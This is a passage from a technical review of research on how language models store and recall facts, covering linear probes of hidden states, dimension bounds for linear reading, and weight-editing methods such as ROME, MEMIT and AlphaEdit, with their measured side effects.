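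The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, it ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. For people, the input embeddings gave only 0.44, and the best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the network. This fits the view that layers add the attributes step by step.

Ravfogel and colleagues had used a language model to compile these facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to the Wikidata database. They kept only facts for which the model being tested ranked the answer's first token among its top three. In the three models, the probe ranked the right token first for 53–55% of facts, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

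Many attributes of new subjects are therefore linearly readable, but the majority baseline is easy to beat. A trained probe can learn to infer an attribute from something else in the hidden state, such as a person's birthplace from a French-sounding name. Hernandez and colleagues avoid some of this risk by computing the LRE from the model's own derivatives, though their method misses relations that a trained probe can find. A stronger baseline for the probes would predict the answer from the subject's name alone.

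### Reading, using and looking up

Faithfulness and probe accuracy are evidence only that an affine map can read an attribute from the subject's hidden state. They don't establish that the model itself uses the direction the map reads, a distinction Lee and colleagues make for features in general. They also don't establish that the lookup that put the attribute in the hidden state is linear.

An attribute can be decoded from a model's hidden state even when the model gives a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask for the capital. GPT-J answered 2% of these prompts correctly. When they applied the relation's LRE to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the right answer ranked first for 54% of them.

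Interventions give better evidence about whether the model uses these directions. In GPT-J, the edits that measure causality succeeded 81% of the time on average, with 99% for capitals and 31% for CEOs. For several relations, they worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole hidden state with another subject's. This shows that the model's answer responds to the edited directions. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them in normal operation, because W is computed from the model's derivatives, so its strong directions affect the output by construction. The edits were also 2.25 times as large as the fitted map implies.

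Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in *Summing Up The Facts* (2024) that several mechanisms add to the score of the right answer. Adding a direction can therefore change the answer even if the model would still recall the fact without that direction. To test whether the direction is necessary, a researcher would have to remove it and check whether recall fails.

Even if a fact can be read linearly from a hidden state and the model uses it, the lookup may not be linear. When an LRE fitted to eight countries gives the correct capital for a ninth, that fact must already be in the ninth country's hidden state, so the layers before the LRE's starting point have done the lookup.

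When names have several tokens, this lookup usually can't be linear, as a small example shows. Suppose Alex Smith and Ben Jones play basketball, while Alex Jones and Ben Smith play baseball. The input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, so a linear map's score for basketball minus its score for baseball is the first name's contribution plus the surname's. This difference has to be positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players. But each pair of players has the same four names between them, so their differences add up to the same total, and no linear map gets all four players right. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it changes both totals equally.

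Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a real lookup of this kind, the recall of athletes' sports, in a series of posts called *Fact Finding* (2023). They extracted five of a pretrained language model's MLP layers, which turn the combined vectors of an athlete's names into the athlete's sport. The extracted network gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses about how it works, but by their own account mostly failed to reverse-engineer it. The computation in a lookup may be hard to interpret even when its input and output are simple.

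This doesn't rule out Meng and colleagues' view of the second MLP matrix as a linear memory. Their keys are activations after the nonlinearity, which can give each full name a key that isn't a sum of terms for each part of the name. The memory would then be linear in these keys but not in the names.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some features don't fit on a single direction even when they are easy to read. Engels and colleagues described one in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. If the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, Monday's vector has a dot product of 0.62 with both Tuesday's and Sunday's. Measuring only along Monday's direction therefore can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, so the model needs both coordinates of the plane.

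The circle of weekday vectors shows that not every feature is one direction, but relations between the days can still be linear maps. "The day after" rotates every vector by 51.4°, which a 2 × 2 matrix does exactly, and "two days after" is a different matrix. Questions in which the number of days varies are harder, because no single affine map of the day's vector and the number's vector can add their angles. Evidence about whether features are one-dimensional therefore doesn't settle whether an LRE will work.

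### How many dimensions linear reading takes

A subject's hidden state might also contain an attribute as a direction that no linear map can read accurately, because linear reading takes more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. For m possible features with at most k active, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough for linear reading and about k log(m/k) are enough for nonlinear decoding. They also prove that linear reading needs at least about (k² / log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. Both formulas for linear reading leave out constants that depend on ε, the largest error allowed in any feature's strength, where strengths lie between −1 and 1. The nonlinear method finds the strengths with the smallest total absolute value that would produce the observed hidden state.

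The proof that k² log m is enough gives a usable constant. If any two directions of length 1 overlap by less than ε/k, the k active features can together cause an error of at most ε. Random directions achieve this for all pairs with

d = 4k² log m / ε².

For a million features, ten of them active, and an error below 0.5, this formula gives about 22,100 dimensions. The error must be below 0.5 for a threshold to separate features of strength 1 from absent ones. Doubling the number of active features to 20 quadruples the result to about 88,400. It increases the lower bound by a factor of 2.9 and the requirement for nonlinear decoding by a factor of 1.9. The constants in the other two formulas are unknown, so only these growth factors are meaningful for them.

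Many language models have far fewer than 22,100 dimensions, but that figure covers every possible set of ten features, including the worst. In 4,096 dimensions with random directions, ten typical active features cause an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The largest error among a million features is about 0.26, still below 0.5. Linear reading should therefore usually work at this size and fail mainly when the active features overlap in the same direction. Related features in a real model may overlap this way much more often than random ones.

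Garg and colleagues also show that the lower bound still holds for yes-or-no features when the probe has a bias and an activation function, as a single neuron does. So adding one layer of neurons that each read one feature wouldn't remove the limit, although a computation over several layers might.

This suggests another possible reason for the low faithfulness of relations like "father of". The answer may be present as a direction but hidden by the subject's other attributes, so later layers can recover it but an affine map can't. Or it may be nearly absent at that layer, as the entity lens suggests. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a linear and a nonlinear decoder on the same hidden states and testing both on new people. If only the nonlinear decoder works, the answer is present but can't be read linearly. If neither works, the model probably adds it later or gets it from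 somewhere else.

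## Editing facts with the linear memory formula

If the second matrix of an MLP is a linear memory, simple algebra gives the weight change that replaces one stored fact, and how much that change shifts the matrix's output for every other subject. Editing facts in real language models therefore tests the linear model.

### Giving one key a new value

Meng and colleagues call their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Suppose a researcher wants to edit GPT-2 XL so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME computes a key k for the Space Needle by averaging over random prefixes, then searches for a new value v, an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris" when placed at the subject's last token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. This matters because the key represents the subject without the relation, so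 v replaces everything the layer outputs about the Space Needle, not just its location.

The matrix W must then change by some Δ so that it returns v for k. In other words, Δk must equal δ = v − Wk, the difference between the new and old outputs. The simplest choice, δkᵀ/(k·k), shifts the output for every other key in proportion to its overlap with k. ROME instead looks for the Δ that changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible in total. Let the columns of K be a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text, and let C = KKᵀ, which is their covariance up to scale, without centring. Minimising the squared size of ΔK subject to Δk = δ, with a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔC = λkᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and choosing λ so that Δk = δ gives

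Δ = δ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This derivation doesn't need Meng and colleagues' assumption that W is a least-squares solution, so doubts about that assumption don't count against the formula.

In the three-capitals example, suppose we edit the value for France. The simple update does not change the output for Japan, but it shifts the output for South Korea by 0.6δ. ROME's update shifts the output for Japan by −0.29δ and the output for South Korea by 0.37δ. The sum of the squared shifts falls from 0.36 to 0.22 times the squared length of δ. The inverse covariance keeps the total disturbance small, but it does not protect any particular fact.

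Single edits have small side effects in practice. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements, by making 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one for essentially all edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that share the original answer, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the edited facts just as reliably, but lowered that figure to 40.4%.

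*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the required changes in output, the basic update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against changes to the old ones, so the new values are no longer exact. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. When ROME made the same edits one after another, the model did so only 21.0% of the time, compared with 26.4% before any editing. One likely reason is that MEMIT accounts for the overlaps between all the new keys, while each ROME edit ignores the keys of earlier edits.

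### How much one edit shifts another fact

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when ROME's formula is applied repeatedly. After n edits, the matrix's output for another key kⱼ has changed by

p(1, j) δ₁ + p(2, j) δ₂ + … + p(n, j) δₙ, where p(i, j) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ.

The overlap coefficient p(i, j) is the dot product of the two keys after whitening, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. If it is 0, edit i has no effect on fact j. If it is 1, the output for fact j shifts as much as the output for the edited fact. The formula also applies to facts edited earlier, so the first edits in a long series receive the most interference.

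This sum is exact for edits to a single layer, because changing a layer's second matrix doesn't change the keys that reach it at the subject's last token. With MEMIT, edits to earlier layers also change the keys in later ones.

Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In every layer of every model, the values peaked sharply at zero and had heavy tails, so large overlaps were rare but much more common than a Gaussian curve would predict. Without whitening, the angles between keys did not tend towards 90°. Whitening itself produces small overlaps, so the peak is weak evidence that the models keep facts separate.

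The largest overlaps in the first layer probably occur because the names end in the same token, and probably have little to do with facts. In GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 ordered pairs had p = 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. One pair was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and another was Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and names with the same last token have identical keys there. Hu and colleagues instead conclude that such pairs are closely related and that an edit to one would change the other. But ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, where the key can also reflect the rest of the name.

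Hu and colleagues also report less overlap in larger models. Their main evidence is that kurtosis, which measures how extreme a distribution's tails are compared with its typical values, rises with model size. Kurtosis is a poor measure of overlap because doubling every p would leave it unchanged. Their lists of the most similar pairs are better evidence. The twentieth-highest value in the first layer was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. Some decline is expected because larger models have longer keys.

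### Does interference grow linearly?

Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. Their formula doesn't imply this, because its terms can cancel. Suppose every edit requires a change of the same length, and each edited fact's overlap with one particular unedited fact is 0.02 in size. If all the resulting shifts to the unedited fact point the same way, 500 edits shift it by 500 × 0.02 = 10 times the size of one edit. If their signs are random, the typical total shift is √500 × 0.02, or about 0.45 times the size of one edit.

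The measured overlaps average about zero, which fits random signs better. That average covers all pairs, so a particular fact could still have mostly positive overlaps and faster growth. Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J with ROME until it forgot unrelated facts. The model's confidence in those facts fell, but the experiment didn't measure the signs of the shifts or how fast they added up.

The figure of 0.45 may still be too low, partly because of the heavy tails. A single edit with p = 0.5 shifts a fact more than 500 random overlaps of 0.02 typically do. The required changes may also grow as the model deteriorates. If each edit must also undo the interference that its own subject has built up, and the signs are random, the squared interference after n edits is about (1 + p²)ⁿ − 1, in units of one edit's squared size. For p = 0.02, taking the square root gives a total interference of 0.47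 after 500 edits, close to the simple estimate. After 10,000 edits it gives 7.3 instead of 2.0, because growth becomes exponential after roughly 1/p² = 2,500 edits.

This could explain a pattern in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). When MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, forgetting was gradual at first and became catastrophic after about 1,400 edits. GPT-2 XL showed only gradual forgetting. But steady interference can also cause a sudden drop in accuracy, because a fact stays correct until a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. For the same reason, non-zero overlaps don't by themselves make long-term editing impossible, although Hu and colleagues suggest they do. The overlaps prevent an edit from leaving all other outputs exactly unchanged, but the model can still recall facts correctly when those outputs change slightly.

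### Editing only in unused directions

ROME's inverse covariance already favours directions that ordinary keys rarely use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts edits to those directions. It takes the keys K of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes KKᵀ and keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 0.01. Every update has the form ΔP, where P is the projection onto these eigenvectors, and an extra term in the objective protects earlier edits.

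If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, P would map all the preserved keys to zero, and no edit could change the matrix's output for them. But GPT-2 XL's keys have only 6,400 dimensions, and 100,000 varied keys will usually use all of them to some extent. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other facts only if their keys also stay out of the permitted directions. It can also require large updates. If only a tenth of a key's length lies in the permitted directions, an exact edit must be ten times as large as the simple outer-product update.

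After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edited facts with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model, since MEMIT did almost as well on GPT-J, at 98.6%. Even with AlphaEdit, edits to Llama 3 8B affected similar subjects that weren't edited. The share of these for which the correct answer was more probable than the new one fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit protects a general sample of keys, but this evidently doesn't protect the facts most similar to the edited ones.

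*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000, whereas the original tests stopped at 3,000. The table shows the percentage of edited facts for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
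| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Since the score compares only two answers, random guessing would score about 50%. All four models scored about that after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's near-complete recovery is hard to explain because the edits were cumulative, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an evaluation artefact. The exact point of failure is therefore uncertain. General abilities also declined in some models. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

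The results also varied between newer models. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation step after the MLP is responsible. The linear formula assumes that the model adds the new value to the hidden state unchanged, but this step rescales it first. AlphaEdit also scored only 48.9% on Phi-3, but this result reveals little about editing because the unedited model scored 46.4% and barely distinguished true answers from false ones.

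### Replacing the whole memory

Garcia and colleagues avoid interference by replacing the old MLP with a new one that stores the complete revised set of facts. They tested this on their task with 16,384 books and authors, using a one-layer transformer. They scored the method by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on edited facts, on paraphrases of them and on unchanged facts.

| Share of facts edited | MLP swap | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME |
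|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.729 | 0.026 |
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.179 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The paper's introduction says that earlier methods fall to about 30% when 10% of facts are edited, which doesn't match these results. MEMIT and ROME have similar scores in the last row but failed in opposite ways. MEMIT kept 99.5% of the unchanged facts but made almost none of the edits, while ROME made 83% of the edits but lost nearly all of the unchanged facts.

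The test was unusually hard for the earlier methods. They changed only the MLP's second matrix, whose keys had 512 dimensions. A linear update can give exact new values to at most 512 independent keys, but editing 10% of the facts meant changing 1,638. The keys of the 14,746 facts to preserve would also normally span all 512 dimensions, leaving no unused directions for the edits. In a second experiment, Garcia and colleagues used a constructed MLP with 1,024 hidden units, and the best earlier method scored 0.847 when editing 10% of the facts. The wider layer probably helped, although they also built the MLP differently.

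The swap had advantages that a pretrained model wouldn't offer. As in their capacity tests, Garcia and colleagues trained a modified transformer around a frozen MLP, and they gave the transformer a separate small component for learning sentence patterns. Most importantly, building the replacement requires a list of every fact in the old MLP, which nobody has for a pretrained language model. The MLPs in a pretrained model also do more than store facts. In an earlier version of the experiment, Dugan and colleagues reported about twice the score of previous methods when they changed 10% of the facts.

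### Whether a successful edit locates the fact

There is reason to doubt Meng and colleagues' view that ROME's success is evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts. ROME first searches for an output v that makes the model give the new answer. Its update then makes W return v for k whatever W contained before, even random entries. A successful edit is therefore evidence that later layers respond to the subject's vector at that point, but the original fact could be stored elsewhere.

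Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between causal tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the effect of restoring an MLP layer in causal tracing with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. If editing worked by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

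One reply is that tracing and editing agree on average. Meng and colleagues found that edits carry over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which is also where tracing finds the largest average effects. This supports their general account of where subjects are processed, but it doesn't help locate individual facts, which is what Hase and colleagues examined.

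Another possible reply is that the two methods have different goals, since tracing restores a true answer and editing imposes a false one. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the subject, as tracing does, and editing the model to give the true answer anyway. Tracing then predicted edit success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. So tracing seems to measure something real about recall, though it is of little use for choosing where to edit. In line with this, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) chooses its layers by testing how well edits work in them.

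Erasing a fact tests storage more directly than overriding it, because a strong new signal can outweigh a fact that other layers still supply. If one matrix held the fact, removing its contribution for that subject should make the model forget. Hase and colleagues tested erasure along with other edits, and found that tracing predicted the success of erasure less well than the success of edits that had to restore the true answer under noise. We would expect this if several layers can supply the same fact.
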